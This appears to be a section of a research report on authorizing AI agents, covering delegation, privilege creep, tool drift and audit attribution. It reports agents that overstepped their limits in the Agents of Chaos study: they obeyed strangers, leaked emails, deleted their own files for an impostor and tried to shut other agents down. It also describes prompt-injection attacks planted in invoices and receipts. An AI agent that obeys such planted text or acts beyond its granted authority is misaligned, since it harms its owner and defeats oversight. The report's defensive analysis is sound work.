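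Language models make this problem harder than it was for the compiler. The compiler received the file name separately from the source code, whereas a model receives its instructions and the invoice as one stream of text. Zhou and Zhang propose letting information influence a decision without granting authority. For example, the invoice can supply the amount but can't approve a new bank account for the payment. To apply this rule, a system has to track the source of each piece of information and enforce the rule outside the model.

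Ibrahim and Li treat hidden instructions mainly as a problem of excessive privilege, while Tallam regards authorization and manipulation as separate problems and holds that solving one does not solve the other. Tallam's view fits the case of the inflated claim better, because the agent needs the authority to file claims.

### Agents that took instructions from strangers

*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) tested six persistent agents running on OpenClaw, an open-source framework that connects a model to tools, memory and messaging. Four used the model Kimi K2.5 and two used Claude Opus 4.6. Each agent had a human owner, its own virtual machine and its own email account, and also communicated through the chat service Discord. The agents faced no restrictions on their tools and could edit their own instructions. For two weeks, twenty AI researchers interacted with them,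 often trying to make them fail.

The agents did most of what people other than their owners asked, unless it looked obviously harmful. They ran commands and moved files for researchers who had no authority over them. One agent gave a non-owner a list of 124 emails, then the full text of nine that had nothing to do with that person. Another refused to reveal a Social Security number but sent the entire email containing it.

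Impersonating an owner was sometimes easy. One researcher changed a Discord display name to match the owner's. The agent noticed the impersonation in the existing channel because the permanent user ID didn't match. When the researcher opened a new private channel, the agent accepted the name, deleted its own memory and instruction files, and let the impostor reassign administrative access.

In another case, a non-owner persuaded an agent to store a link to a shared set of rules that the non-owner could still edit. The non-owner thus gained lasting influence over the agent without holding its credentials. After the rules changed, the agent removed people from the chat server and tried to get other agents to shut down. It also sent the link to another agent without being asked.

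The agents also resisted some attacks. One refused to alter stored emails despite repeated arguments. Another noticed that a researcher was making the same suspicious requests to it and a second agent, and warned the second agent, which then became more cautious. Two agents correctly rejected an email claiming that an impostor had taken over their owner's accounts, although they checked the claim by sending a question to the account that had supposedly been taken over.

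Shapira and colleagues set out to show that these failures can happen, not to estimate how often they do. They were looking for weaknesses, the agents had unusually free access, and newer models may refuse more requests. But the cases are good evidence that giving an agent its own account doesn't by itself establish whose instructions it should follow. The researchers attribute many of the failures to the lack of a "stakeholder model", a reliable representation of whom the agent serves and what it owes to everyone else.

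Access controls could have prevented some of the failures, even with the same model. A stranger has no rights over the owner's mailbox, so under the intersection rule an agent working for that stranger couldn't have opened it, however persuasive the request. The system would need to identify the requester outside the model, from something like the permanent user ID. Access controls would help less with the shared rules, because the agent might read them while working for its real owner.

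### Tying an agent to its user and task

South, Marro and colleagues (2025), in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, proposed a way for outside services to verify that they are dealing with an AI agent, that the agent acts for a specific person, and that it has the permissions needed for specific actions. The design extends OAuth and OpenID Connect, a sign-in standard built on OAuth. A signed credential links the agent's identity to the user's and lists the permissions the user has delegated.

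The credential can also describe the agent's limitations. In one example, a doctor uses a text-only agent to review a patient's records, which include a specialist's video assessment. The agent can't process the video, so it gives a recommendation without it. The doctor overlooks the agent's standard warning about missing information. If the credential had included the agent's text-only limit, the records system could have sent the video to a person for review.

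To make tasks easier to specify, South and colleagues also propose translating instructions in ordinary language into access rules that people can audit. But translating "claim back my Leeds trip" means deciding whether it covers, say, a taxi booked by a colleague. Alice's signature can prove that she approved the resulting rules, but not that they match what she meant.

Later proposals tie authority more closely to specific actions. PAuth, which Tallam summarises, works out from the task description which calls the agent should make to each service, and tracks where the values in those calls come from. In its designers' tests, it completed every harmless task and raised a warning for every injected attack. Zhou and Zhang describe SUDP, in which the user approves a standardised description of an operation. A separate custodian holds the credentials, checks that the operation matches the approval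 and carries it out, so the agent never holds a reusable key.

Ibrahim and Li model delegation on contract law, where one party transfers a duty to another under agreed conditions. Their system stores each delegation as a link in a graph of users, agents and resources, with conditions such as "valid only on the company network". It evaluates those conditions when the agent makes a request, whereas an OAuth token's contents stay the same after the server issues it. An organisation can keep its existing access rules and add the delegation checks, so an agent's request has to pass both.

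### Shared agents, absent users and other organisations

The Alice example is easy because one person asks for one thing and everybody works for the same company. Delegation is harder when people share an agent. Suppose Alice may see the travel budget and salaries, while Bob may see the travel budget and supplier contracts. If an agent in their group chat combines their permissions, each can learn things that only the other may see. The agent could instead use only the permissions of whoever asks. That works in a private chat, but if Alice asks about salaries in the group chat, Bob can read the answer.

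When the agent answers the whole group, the safe choice is to use only what everyone is permitted to see, which here is the travel budget. As more people join, this shared set may shrink until the agent has nothing useful to say. The agent could also leak information from memory. If it looked up salaries for Alice on Monday, it could repeat them to Bob on Tuesday without making a new request that the salary system could refuse.

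South reports in the OpenID Foundation's white paper that no popular protocol supports agents shared by several people. A company could use the requester's permissions to fetch information, use the audience's permissions to decide what the agent may post, and keep a separate memory for each user. This depends on the software having accurate information about who can read each channel. Shapira and colleagues found that agents couldn't reliably work this out on their own. One agent said it would reply only by email but also posted its reply in a public channel.

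Delegation is also hard when work continues after the user has left. Suppose Alice asks the agent on Friday to file her claim once the hotel's invoice arrives, and then logs off. Her original token will have expired by Monday. RFC 8693 allows the server to issue a refresh token for such situations, which lets the agent finish the task but also lets it use her authority all weekend.

With transaction tokens, a program can start the task on Monday and request a new short-lived token in Alice's name. The draft allows the program to identify her with unsigned data, and calls the result impersonation. That request doesn't prove that Alice asked for the work, so the token service has to rely on its own rules about which programs may act for which users. A signed record of Friday's instruction would be better evidence.

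The agent's authority should also depend on what is true on Monday. Zhou and Zhang point out that a changed contact or withdrawn approval can invalidate a message already waiting to be sent, and that a second agent may keep working after the first has changed its plan. Ibrahim and Li's checks at the time of the request would help. If Alice has left the company by Monday, the request should fail, although withdrawing her authority from every system that relies on it is a deprovisioning problem.

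When a delegation chain crosses organisations, each one has to decide which of the other's statements to trust. Suppose the hotel never sends the invoice and the receipts agent asks the hotel's agent for a copy. The hotel has no record of what Alice may do at her company, so it has to trust the company's statement that the agent represents her, and then decide under its own rules whether she may have the invoice. The company's agent also has to verify that it is talking to the hotel. South and colleagues give a similar example in which a hospital's agent deals with an insurer's agent, and a third party could impersonate the hospital to submit false claims.

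Transaction tokens are valid only within one trust domain, so the hotel couldn't accept one. *Txn-Token Chaining Profile* (Fletcher, 2026) proposes a way to carry the user's identity and authorization to a partner without exposing the company's internal credentials. *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) notes that existing standards still lack a consistent way to represent delegation across different kinds of token. Even with a common format, the two companies have to agree on what permissions mean. For example, the hotel's system can't enforce "share with approved recipients only" unless it can check which recipients Alice's company has approved.

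### Human approval and consent fatigue

A company can require a person to approve an agent's important actions. Alice would catch an inflated amount in her claim if she read it carefully before the agent filed it. But the approval has to come from the right person. In *Agents of Chaos*, a researcher asked an agent to delete an email containing a secret. The agent had no tool for deleting emails, so it proposed resetting its email setup and asked the researcher twice to confirm. The researcher, who wasn't the agent's owner, approved both times. The reset cut off the agent's access to its email but left the secret on the mail provider's server.

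The main objection to approval is consent fatigue. South expects users to face thousands of authorization requests as agents multiply, and to begin approving them by reflex. This forecast is plausible, since someone who has approved 500 harmless requests has little reason to read the next one closely. A careless approval can also be worse than none, because it leaves a record that a person agreed.

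Letting software decide avoids fatigue but introduces other errors. Tallam cites an evaluation in which the permission system of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had a false negative rate of 81% on deliberately ambiguous cases. The system's classifier never checked 36.8% of the actions that changed something, because the agent made them by editing files. The evaluators chose hard cases, so the results don't show how the system performs in ordinary use, but they are a reason not to rely on a classifier alone.

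A better way to reduce consent fatigue is for the person to approve a bounded plan in advance. Alice could let the agent read receipts from 3 to 5 March and file one claim of up to £300 by Friday, payable to the bank account already on record. The agent would interrupt her only if it needed to exceed those limits. In *Provable Authority*, Blackburn, Hines and colleagues (2026) describe such a system for payments, which their company, ChainIT, is developing. An agent acts alone within its limits, but a person must approve the exact transaction for a new payee, a changed destination or a higher amount. The system also reserves money against the limit before each payment, so two simultaneous requests can't both spend the same allowance.

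How much this reduces interruptions depends on where the limits are set. Tallam summarises one delegation protocol under which agents carried out 79.5% of actions on their own, the system blocked 14.4%, and 6.1% went to a person. That is far fewer than if a person had to approve every action, but an agent attempting 1,000 actions a day would still send them about 61 requests.

South objects that advance approval conflicts with least privilege, because the user has to authorise steps that may prove unnecessary. The agent also may not know its plan at the start. Zhou and Zhang add that different plans for the same goal can need different permissions. An agent preparing a report could process records locally or send them to an outside service, and a user who approved only "prepare the report" might not have agreed to sending them out.

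Approving the work in two stages would reduce this problem. Alice could first let the agent read her receipts, with no power to send or change anything. Once the agent had found the cost of the trip, it could ask her to approve one claim, including its amount and destination. This works well for expenses because the task is familiar and the final step is easy to describe. For open-ended work, a plan broad enough to avoid interruptions may permit almost anything, while a narrow one brings back the constant requests for approval.

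## Privilege creep: how identities come to hold more access than they need

Privilege creep is the growth over time of permissions that an identity holds beyond those it needs. People also use the term for any identity with too much access, which conflates two problems. An identity may be granted too much access at the start, or it may start with the right access and end up with too much because its work changed and nobody removed the permissions it no longer needed. Someone tired of approving an agent's requests can also stop them by giving the agent broad permissions that never expire.

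Suppose the company's pay agent needs to read timesheets. If the administrator who sets it up lets it read every personnel file, it has excess access from the start. If it gets access to the bank's portal in March to trace a failed payment and still has that access in September, it has accumulated excess access. A more careful setup would have prevented only the first problem. An expiry date on the portal access would have helped with the second.

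### Too much access from the start

On Amazon Web Services (AWS), the quickest way to get a program working is to grant permissions with an asterisk, called a wildcard, instead of listing them one by one. In *Permissions on the Loose*, Yeboah-Duako and Datta (2026) analysed 789 serverless applications, which consist of small functions that the cloud provider runs on demand, and found wildcards in the permissions of 184. Seven allowed every action on every resource in the AWS account.

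Writing one set of permissions is also quicker than writing several, and 88.6% of the applications had a single set for all their functions. One task-list application had five functions that each needed one database permission, but all five had the same six permissions. An attacker who took over the function that lists tasks could therefore also delete them.

Developers often don't know in advance what a program will need, so they grant what they expect it to need. One application had 126 grants for an image-recognition service that its code never called. In another, 517 of 570 grants were for a deployment tool that the application didn't use while running. Engineers setting up a second program often start from a role that already works for the first, which copies the unneeded permissions too. Testing doesn't catch them, because a test can fail when a permission is missing but not because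 a program has one it doesn't need.

An agent's access needs are harder to predict because its tasks vary. In *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents*, Noyan describes the typical business agent as having a fixed set of credentials, chosen at setup, for every tool its role might need. AWS's customer guidance lists giving agents access to every available tool as a common mistake.

Sometimes an identity holds more access than it needs because the service offers no narrower permission. *OAuthHub* (2026) examined 62 apps from Google's Marketplace and concluded that Google's scopes are too coarse, so apps have to fetch raw data and filter it themselves. These were ordinary apps, not agents, but an agent that connects to Google through OAuth has to choose from the same scopes.

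### Access that nobody removes

Administrators keep old permissions, like old accounts, because only removing them can cause problems that people notice. If somebody removes a permission that the year-end tax run needs, the run fails in January and everybody knows whose change caused it. Microsoft points out that developers sometimes write a workload's identity directly into code, which makes the identity hard to clean up without unintended consequences.

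An identity can also gain permissions that nobody chose to grant it. Many customers rely on ready-made policies that the cloud provider maintains. Yeboah-Duako and Datta recount that in December 2021, AWS mistakenly added permission to read stored files to a policy that should have allowed access only to descriptions of them. Wildcards have a similar effect, because they cover any matching action that the provider adds later. In its *2024 State of Multicloud Security Report* (2024), Microsoft counted more than 51,000 permissions in 2023, up from 40,000 in 2022. An identity with access to everything would have gained thousands of permissions that year even if its owner changed nothing.

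### An illustrative model of accumulation

A simple model with assumed numbers illustrates how quickly unneeded permissions build up. Suppose an agent receives four new permissions a month and needs each for one month, so it needs four at any given time. Administrators review its access every six months and catch half of the stale permissions each time.

A permission can go stale at any point between two reviews, so on average it waits half an interval for the next one. If each review has a probability p of catching it, it takes 1/p reviews on average, with T months between them. The mean excess retention is therefore

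T × (1/p − 1/2) = 6 × (1/0.5 − 1/2) = 9 months

The agent keeps each permission for an average of ten months but needs it for only one. At four new permissions a month, it ends up with about 40 when it needs only four. It already has about 30 by the end of the first year.

If the agent instead needs each permission for only one day, it holds slightly fewer permissions than before, about 36, but on average it needs only 0.13 at a time. The ratio of permissions held to permissions needed rises from 10 to about 270.

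| How permissions end | Ratio if each need lasts a month | Ratio if each need lasts a day |
|---|---|---|
| Review every six months, catching half | 10 | 271 |
| Review every six months, catching everything | 4 | 91 |
| Review every month, catching half | 2.5 | 46 |
| Review every week, catching half | 1.35 | 11.5 |
| Automatic expiry one day after the need ends | 1.03 | 2 |

For short tasks, even perfect reviews every six months leave the agent with 91 times the access it needs. Reviewing more often helps, but a company with thousands of agents could hardly have people check each one every week, and even weekly reviews would leave a large excess. Human review works on a scale of months, while an agent's tasks take minutes or hours, so the permissions need to expire automatically.

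An agent can also do more tasks when they are short. If it received four new permissions a day instead of four a month, and needed each for a day, it would hold about 1,080 while needing four. A real agent would probably hold fewer, because the permissions would not all be different. A service may have only a few dozen, and the agent would then end up with all of them. An agent that repeats the same work would also need some of its old permissions again, so the model overstates the excess for routine jobs.

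However, the model overstates how well reviews work. It treats every review as an independent chance to catch each stale permission, but a permission that looks necessary in June will probably look necessary in December. If reviewers could never recognise half of the stale permissions, those would build up without limit at two a month, reaching about 120 after five years.

### Why periodic reviews miss so much

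Earlier research on access reviews helps explain why reviewers miss things, though it doesn't supply a real catch rate and covers access held by people, not by programs or agents. *To authorize or not authorize* (2014) used interviews to study how organisations review access and identified five difficulties: scale, technical complexity, frequency, human error and exceptional cases. A reviewer needs to understand the users, their jobs, their access rights and the history of the policy. A manager faced with several hundred lines of cryptic permission names is unlikely to know all that, and approving everything is the easiest way to finish.

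The problem seems to extend beyond a few careless firms. Sinclair and Smith, in *Preventative Directions For Insider Threat Mitigation Via Access Control*, studied technologists in finance, health care and other industries, and found a gap between what these technologists wanted and what researchers and vendors could offer. Sinclair (2013), in *Access Control In and For the Real World*, later reported two qualitative studies with 52 participants from four companies, and called current practice "dysfunctional at best". Four companies are too few to establish how common the failures are, and the work is more than a decade old. Software access is also harder to review than employee access, because a manager can ask an employee whether she still uses the bank's portal but can't ask a payroll program. An AI agent can answer, but without reliable records its answer would be a guess.

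Better displays help reviewers somewhat. *Improving Access Review with AuthzMap*, a summary from LERSSE, a computer security laboratory at the University of British Columbia, describes an interface designed around the information reviewers need. In experiments led by Pooya Jaferian, the interface made reviews more efficient than two existing methods did in most scenarios. Reviewers are less tempted to approve everything when reviews are faster, but they still have to find out whether a program needs the access it has.

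### What the measurements show

The most quoted figures on unused permissions come from two Microsoft reports. In 2023, Microsoft reported that identities used 1% of their granted permissions and that workload identities used less than 5%. A year later, it put the figures at 2% and 3%, respectively. The second report covered 209 million identities in the cloud environments of customers using Microsoft's permissions-management product.

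These percentages are low partly because of how Microsoft counts. Both reports found that more than half of identities had access to every permission and every resource. An identity that had all 51,000 permissions and regularly used 500 of them would be unusually busy but would score 1%. A few thousand surplus permissions to read harmless settings also count for far more than a single permission to delete the payroll database. An unused permission isn't always unneeded, since a program that restores backups may go years without using its most important permission.

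The inactivity figures are harder to interpret. Microsoft calls an identity inactive if it has used none of its permissions for 90 days, so a program that runs once a year would count. The 2023 report said that more than 80% of workload identities were inactive, double the share in 2021, and the 2024 report said that the share had fallen to 40%. Microsoft partly credits its own product for the fall, and customers who had used the product since 2022 also improved by 21 points on its index of permission risk. Some of them probably did remove inactive identities. But the share doubled and then halved within about two years, which suggests that the organisations in the sample changed too, and Microsoft gives no comparison group. The 2024 report also says that there are ten workload identities for every human one, but its totals of 174.3 million workload identities and 34.5 million human ones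 give a ratio of about five.

Yeboah-Duako and Datta worked out which permissions programs needed by analyzing their code rather than watching them run. In October 2025 they collected public GitHub projects that had at least ten stars and used a popular tool for building serverless applications. Their software traced each function's calls to AWS services and compared the permissions those calls require with the permissions the developer had written. It found excess permissions in 376 of the 789 applications, or 47.7%. The median application had nine permissions and needed one.

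Microsoft's percentage is the share of permissions that identities use, while 47.7% is the share of applications with any excess permissions, so the two can't be compared directly. By Microsoft's measure, the serverless applications look worse, because their code needed only 1,896 of the 538,390 permissions developers granted, or about 0.35%. A minority of applications, the 184 with wildcards, held about 98% of all the permissions granted. They averaged 2,878 each, while the others averaged fewer than 15, so the median is a better guide to an ordinary application than the total.

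Reading code can also miscount excess permissions. The software could miss a call made through another company's library and count a necessary permission as excess. It also kept some permissions that it couldn't match to any call, so it may have undercounted the excess. Yeboah-Duako and Datta checked the results by running applications with only the reduced permissions. On AWS, 21 of 31 functions behaved as they had before, although six of those had also failed under the original permissions. Nine couldn't be tested because of deployment problems, and one stopped working. The sample consists of public code, much of which may never have run in a business, and it excludes Google's and Microsoft's platforms, where developers usually set permissions outside the code.

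Neither source can show that privilege creep happened. If an application has nine permissions and needs one, the developer may have granted all nine at the start, or granted one and added the others over several years. The unused image-recognition permissions could belong to a feature the developers never built (excess at creation) or to one they later removed (accumulation). Microsoft's successive reports don't settle this because they cover different sets of organisations. To measure growth, researchers would have to follow the same identities over time and record when each one gained, last used and lost each permission. They could do part of this for the serverless applications, because GitHub keeps old versions of the code.

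### Excess permissions in agents and their connectors

Direct measurements of agents are newer and smaller, and most cover excess access granted at creation. In *MiniScope*, Zhu, Tseng and colleagues (2025) examined nine connectors, the components through which ChatGPT and Claude reach services such as Gmail. Six requested broader permissions than their advertised tools needed.

| Connector | Operations it could perform | Operations under the narrowest permissions |
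|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, Gmail | 50 | 32 |
| ChatGPT, Google Calendar | 12 | 5 |
| ChatGPT, Notion | 32 | 13 |
| ChatGPT, Dropbox | 44 | 25 |
| Claude, Google file storage | 45 | 27 |
| Claude, Notion | 32 | 29 |

ChatGPT's Gmail and calendar connectors requested permission to change and delete items, even though the product described the connectors as read-only. Claude's extra access to Google files was optional. Both products' connectors may have changed since December 2025. The excess is much smaller than in the cloud studies, at most about two and a half times what was necessary, because these services have fewer permissions to grant.

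An agent can also worsen the problem by choosing a more powerful tool than the task requires. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites tests covering 544 scenarios, in which six of eleven agents did this in more than 30% of cases. Some tasks will need the powerful tools, so it makes more sense for a company to decide outside the model which tools are available for each task than to remove the powerful ones entirely.

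Microsoft's *Least privilege for AI agents* (2026) says that organisations are deploying agents faster than they are adapting their permission systems. The claim is plausible, but Microsoft sells permission systems and so has a commercial interest in making it. Nobody seems to have tracked a group of business agents for a year or two to see whether they accumulate permissions, as service accounts are thought to have done.

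### Tool-set drift

An agent can do only what its permissions allow and its tools support. Access reviews cover the permissions, but the tools can change too. This change, called tool-set drift, can let an agent do more than before without any new grant of permission.

Suppose the pay agent has permission to read, send and delete messages in the complaints mailbox, but its only mail tool is a search function. The tool's supplier then adds a delete function in a routine update. The agent can now delete complaints, yet nobody has seen a consent screen, and the next review will show the same permissions as the last one. When Zhu and colleagues examined ChatGPT's Gmail connector, its users had already granted permission to delete, so a new delete function would not have required their approval.

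Changes to existing tools are harder still to spot. If a "send report" tool starts emailing reports to outside recipients instead of saving them in a company folder, the agent's tool list looks the same. Its permission list may look the same too, because the tool can send the email with its own credentials.

The supply of tools is growing fast enough to make this a practical concern. Surapani and colleagues cite a count of 177,436 agent tools created between November 2024 and February 2026 in public projects that use the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools. A rising share of these tools take actions instead of only retrieving information. The count doesn't measure how often businesses add these tools to existing agents, but an agent that can discover tools by itself doesn't need to wait for an administrator to add them.

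Narrow permissions are the best protection against drift in tools that use the agent's own credentials. If the pay agent's token only allows reading, the new delete function will fail. Giving agents broad permissions at the start is therefore more dangerous than current misuse suggests, because those permissions can also cover tools that don't exist yet.

Surapani and colleagues recommend requiring fresh approval for new or altered tools. One reason to do so is that narrow permissions can't contain every change. Shajari (2026), in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, proposes tying authority to the evidence that justified it, such as test results for a particular model and set of tools. If an update makes that evidence outdated, the system reduces the agent's authority until somebody supplies new evidence. It also numbers each version of the authority.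 If a trading agent queues an order under version 41 and the system then lowers the agent's trading limit under version 42, the system rejects the order before it reaches the broker.

Shajari tested this only with a simulated broker. In a business, the difficult part would be deciding which updates matter. Suppliers may change their tools every week, and if the system suspended the agent each time, people would soon get annoyed and switch it off. Shajari's design is meant to avoid this by rechecking only the evidence that a change affects, but that requires someone to have recorded what each piece of evidence depends on.

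### Permissions that expire after each step

An agent can accumulate unnecessary permissions within a single task as well as over months. *CreepScope* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measures this by counting the unnecessary permissions an agent holds at each step and adding them up. For example, suppose an agent reads a file, changes a setting and sends a message, and each step requires a different permission. If the agent holds all three throughout, it has two unnecessary permissions at every step, for a total of six. If it gets each permission when it first needs it and then keeps it, the total is three (none, then one, then two). If each permission expires after its step, the total is zero.

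Yu and colleagues applied four policies to 12 constructed tasks of four to seven steps each. The table shows the averages per task.

| Policy | Total unnecessary permissions, summed over steps | Part left over after use |
|---|---|---|
| Everything available in that area of work | 117.33 | 13 |
| All of the task's permissions from the start | 26 | 13 |
| Each permission when first needed, then kept | 13 | 13 |
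| Each permission only for its own step | 0 | 0 |

Better scoping at the start removes most of the excess, and waiting until a permission is needed halves what remains. But the leftovers stay at 13 until permissions expire. The Model Context Protocol gives the common advice to start with minimal scopes and request more when necessary, according to *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026). An agent that follows this advice but never gives up permissions will still accumulate them.

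The figures follow from how Yu and colleagues built the tasks. No task needed the same permission twice, and the system knew in advance which permission each step required. They also ran a small test in which the model Qwen2 7B read a message, drafted and sent a reply, and archived the original. After sending the reply, the model received a fake delivery receipt with an instruction to send another message to an outsider. That second message went out in all nine runs in which permissions persisted and in none of the three in which they expired. The agent finished its legitimate work in every run. Expiry worked here because the fake receipt came after the sending step. A hidden instruction in the original message could have influenced the reply while the agent still had permission to send it.

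### Working out the narrowest permissions automatically

A real system has to work out what access each step needs, and MiniScope, which Zhu and colleagues built, calculates it. MiniScope uses a service's public documentation to list which operations each OAuth scope allows. When a user makes a request, the agent submits a plan of the operations it wants to perform. MiniScope finds the set of scopes that covers the plan while allowing as few operations as possible, and asks the user to approve any of those scopes the agent doesn't already have. It then blocks operations outside the approved scopes.

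Calculating the scopes is more reliable than asking a language model to choose them. Zhu and colleagues compared the two methods on made-up requests for ten real applications. For tasks spanning several applications, GPT-5's choices allowed 12% more operations than MiniScope's on average, and the open model Qwen3-30B's choices allowed more than twice as many. Newer models would probably do better, but the calculation adds only 1–6% to the time a task takes.

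*Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* points out, however, that a task may have several minimal sets of permissions, none of which contains another. For example, the pay agent might find an employee's manager either in the organisation chart or in her email. MiniScope chooses between such sets by counting operations, but a scope with one dangerous operation can be worse than a scope with ten harmless ones.

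MiniScope's main drawback is that it interrupts users. In a simulation of three months of Gmail use, it prompted the simulated user to confirm 18% to 60% of requests, depending on how cautious that user was. Users can allow a scope once, for the current session or always. Scopes granted for a session disappear when the session ends, but a user who always picks "always allow" soon gives the agent every scope it has requested. MiniScope keeps these permanent scopes when it calculates what a new task needs, so privilege creep returns through consent fatigue. Zhu and colleagues argue that legitimate tasks are unaffected, but they didn't measure how many of them the agents completed.

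*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that controls the details of each agent action as well as its type. A language model reads the user's task and writes rules such as "send Slack messages only to Alice". As the agent learns more, the model can propose changes to the rules. A separate program uses formal logic to check whether each change would narrow or expand what the agent may do. Changes that narrow it take effect automatically, but any expansion needs approval. A hidden instruction might lead the model to propose a dangerous rule, but the model can't put that rule into effect by itself.

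On AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents do office and banking tasks while encountering hidden instructions, Progent cut the attack success rate from 39.9% to 1.0%. On another benchmark, ASB, the rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. Agents completed about as many legitimate tasks as they did without Progent. Of the rule changes, 6% were expansions that needed approval. In the main tests, the system approved them all automatically to imitate a careless user. When a person reviewed them instead, no attack on AgentDojo succeeded.

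In an independent test, *Bounded Agents* (2026) ran Progent on AgentDojo with handwritten rules and also recorded no successful attacks. While under attack, the agents completed 88.5% of the office tasks but only 59.7% of the banking tasks. Agents fail some of these tasks even without restrictions, so the rules don't explain the whole shortfall, but a company shouldn't assume that narrow permissions will work equally well for every kind of job.

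In the AgentDojo tests, agents could also use non-sensitive read-only tools freely, because agents need to gather information before anyone can tell what a task requires. Progent therefore restricted what the agents could change or send much more than what they could read.

Both systems sit between the agent and its tools and don't change the underlying accounts' permissions. MiniScope stores the user's real credentials and attaches them to approved requests. If an attacker steals those credentials, or a tool bypasses the checks, the narrow rules no longer apply, and the possible damage depends on the account's own permissions. So somebody still has to remove the permissions the account doesn't need.

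## Attribution: establishing which agent did what, and for whom

Even an agent with narrow permissions can do damage within them, and the company then has to find out what happened. Attribution means establishing which agent did something, on whose instruction and under what authority. Suppose Alice's expenses agent opens Bob's receipts because of a hidden instruction in her hotel invoice. An investigator would have to answer five questions:

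1. Which running instance of the agent opened the file?
2. What model, instructions and tools did it have at the time?
3. Who asked for the work?
4. What permission allowed it to open the file?
5. What information led it to do so?

The answers can point to different people. In this case, an engineer configured the agent, Alice asked for help with her own claim, an administrator had given the agent access to everyone's receipts, and a stranger wrote the text the agent followed. An investigator who stops after the third question will blame Alice.

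*Cryptographically verifiable authorization for autonomous AI agents* (Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández, 2026) similarly distinguishes evidence of an agent's identity, of its delegated authority, of whether a particular request satisfied the policy, of what the agent then did, and of the history afterwards. None of these covers the fifth question.

### What an ordinary log entry shows

An audit log is a record of who did what in a system, kept for later review. If the agent used its own account, the document store might record this:

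```
{
  "time": "2026-11-12T09:14:07Z",
  "identity": "expenses-agent",
  "source_address": "10.0.4.17",
  "action": "read",
  "resource": "receipts/bob/november.pdf",
  "result": "allowed"
}
```

The entry shows what happened, when, and under which account. The network address may narrow the search to one machine, but several copies of the agent could be running there. The word "allowed" means that some rule permitted the request, without showing which one. The entry has nothing about the agent's configuration, Alice or the invoice. To answer all five questions, it would need fields like these as well:

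```
  "workload": "expenses-agent/copy-12",
  "model_version": "model-2026-10",
  "config_hash": "9f3c...",
  "requested_by": "alice",
  "task": "claim-4471",
  "permission": "read-all-receipts, version 8",
  "recent_inputs": ["alice-message-203", "hotel-invoice-88"]
```

| Question | Ordinary entry | Fields to add | Best source for them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which instance? | Account and network address | Workload | The instance's own certificate |
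| What configuration? | Nothing | Model version, configuration hash | The system that starts the agent |
| On whose instruction? | Nothing | Requester, task | The user's sign-in and delegated token |
| Under what authority? | Only "allowed" | Permission and its version | The access check that approved the request |
| Influenced by what? | Nothing | Recent inputs | The software that feeds documents to the model |

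The model shouldn't fill in any of these fields. If it did, the hidden instruction in the invoice could also make it name Bob as the requester.

No single system has all this information. The document store records which permission it applied but never receives the invoice, while the agent's software handles the invoice but may not record which rule the store used. The company therefore has to combine several logs, and a shared task number makes that much easier. It also has to keep the old configurations, because a hash can verify a saved copy but can't recreate a lost one.

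### Shared keys, borrowed accounts and planted text

Suppose five agents use the same key for the document store. The log then shows only that a request came from one of them or from someone else with a copy of the key. This is why NIST's *Back to the Future*, a blog post by two of its identity specialists, warns that static keys don't prove identity. Network addresses can help if each agent runs on its own machine, but a name field that each agent fills in for itself doesn't help much. A better fix is a gateway that holds the shared key and makes every agent authenticate separately before using it. The document store would still receive the same key with every request, but the gateway's log would show which agent made each one.

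An agent running under an employee's local account causes a different confusion. Developers often run coding agents on their laptops this way because it is convenient. If files disappear, the computer's log shows the developer's name whether she typed the command or the agent issued it. NIST warns that this undermines non-repudiation, the ability to show that somebody did something even if they later deny it. The developer might be blamed for the agent's mistake, or she might delete the files herself and blame the agent. Giving the agent a separate account on the laptop, or running it in a sandbox (a closed-off environment), would at least separate its commands from hers.

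An agent that serves many users needs a reliable record of who asked for each action. The user's sign-in can supply this when one person asks for one thing. In a group chat, however, Alice might ask the agent to summarise the travel budget, and Bob might then tell it to email the summary to a supplier. The email results from both requests, so the log should link to both messages and record whose permissions the system used. If the agent also drew on its memory of an earlier conversation, the log should link to that too.

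When a sub-agent makes an error, the evidence may be in a log that nobody thinks to check. Suppose the receipts agent returns a receipt from Alice's previous trip, and the expenses agent files a claim for the wrong amount. Nested actor fields don't help, because the receipts agent searched under one token and the expenses agent filed the claim under another, so the claims system's log lists only Alice and the expenses agent. If both logs recorded a shared task number, an investigator could find the search and compare the request with the result. If the expenses agent had asked for "the Leeds trip" when Alice had taken two trips there, the mistake began with the request.

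Text planted in a document is the hardest case, since every identity field in the log can be correct. A list of inputs shows that the invoice was in the model's context when it acted, but the agent may have read 40 other documents too. The investigator could rerun the task several times with the invoice and several times without it, because, as Otsuka and colleagues note, the same model can produce different outputs from the same input. If the agent opened Bob's receipts in nine of ten runs with the invoice and in none of ten without it, the invoice would very probably be the cause. But this test requires the same model and configuration, and if the company rents its model, the supplier may have withdrawn that version.

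Keeping every input also creates a large store of sensitive material. The company can instead log a reference to each document and a hash of its contents, and leave the document where it was, but then someone has to make sure nobody deletes it before an investigation.

### What a digital signature proves

Software calculates a digital signature from a message and a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the signer had the private key and that the message hasn't changed since. If the expenses agent signs a claim for £300, nobody can change the amount to £3,000 without invalidating the signature. Signatures are also better evidence than the HMAC values in macaroons, because anyone who can check an HMAC has the secret needed to produce it.

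A valid signature therefore proves that somebody or something used the key, but not why. When a person signs a contract, others can usually infer that she meant to agree to it, because she had a chance to read it and knew what signing meant. But an agent's software may automatically sign every request the model produces, including one caused by a hidden instruction. A thief with the key can produce equally valid signatures. If each copy of an agent has its own key, signatures are good evidence for the first of the five questions but don't answer the third or fifth.

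Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández try to prove more than possession of a key. They describe a request as

q = (agent, action, resource, context, policy version, nonce, time)

where the nonce is a number that the system accepts only once, so that nobody can replay an old request. A valid proof has to meet four conditions together:

right agent ∧ exact request ∧ stated context ∧ policy satisfied

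where ∧ means "and". Without the second condition, an agent could take a proof that it may read Alice's receipts and use it to read Bob's. The design uses a zero-knowledge proof, a method of showing that a statement is true without revealing the private details behind it. The expenses agent could show that Alice's seniority entitles her to a certain hotel rate, for example, without disclosing her grade.

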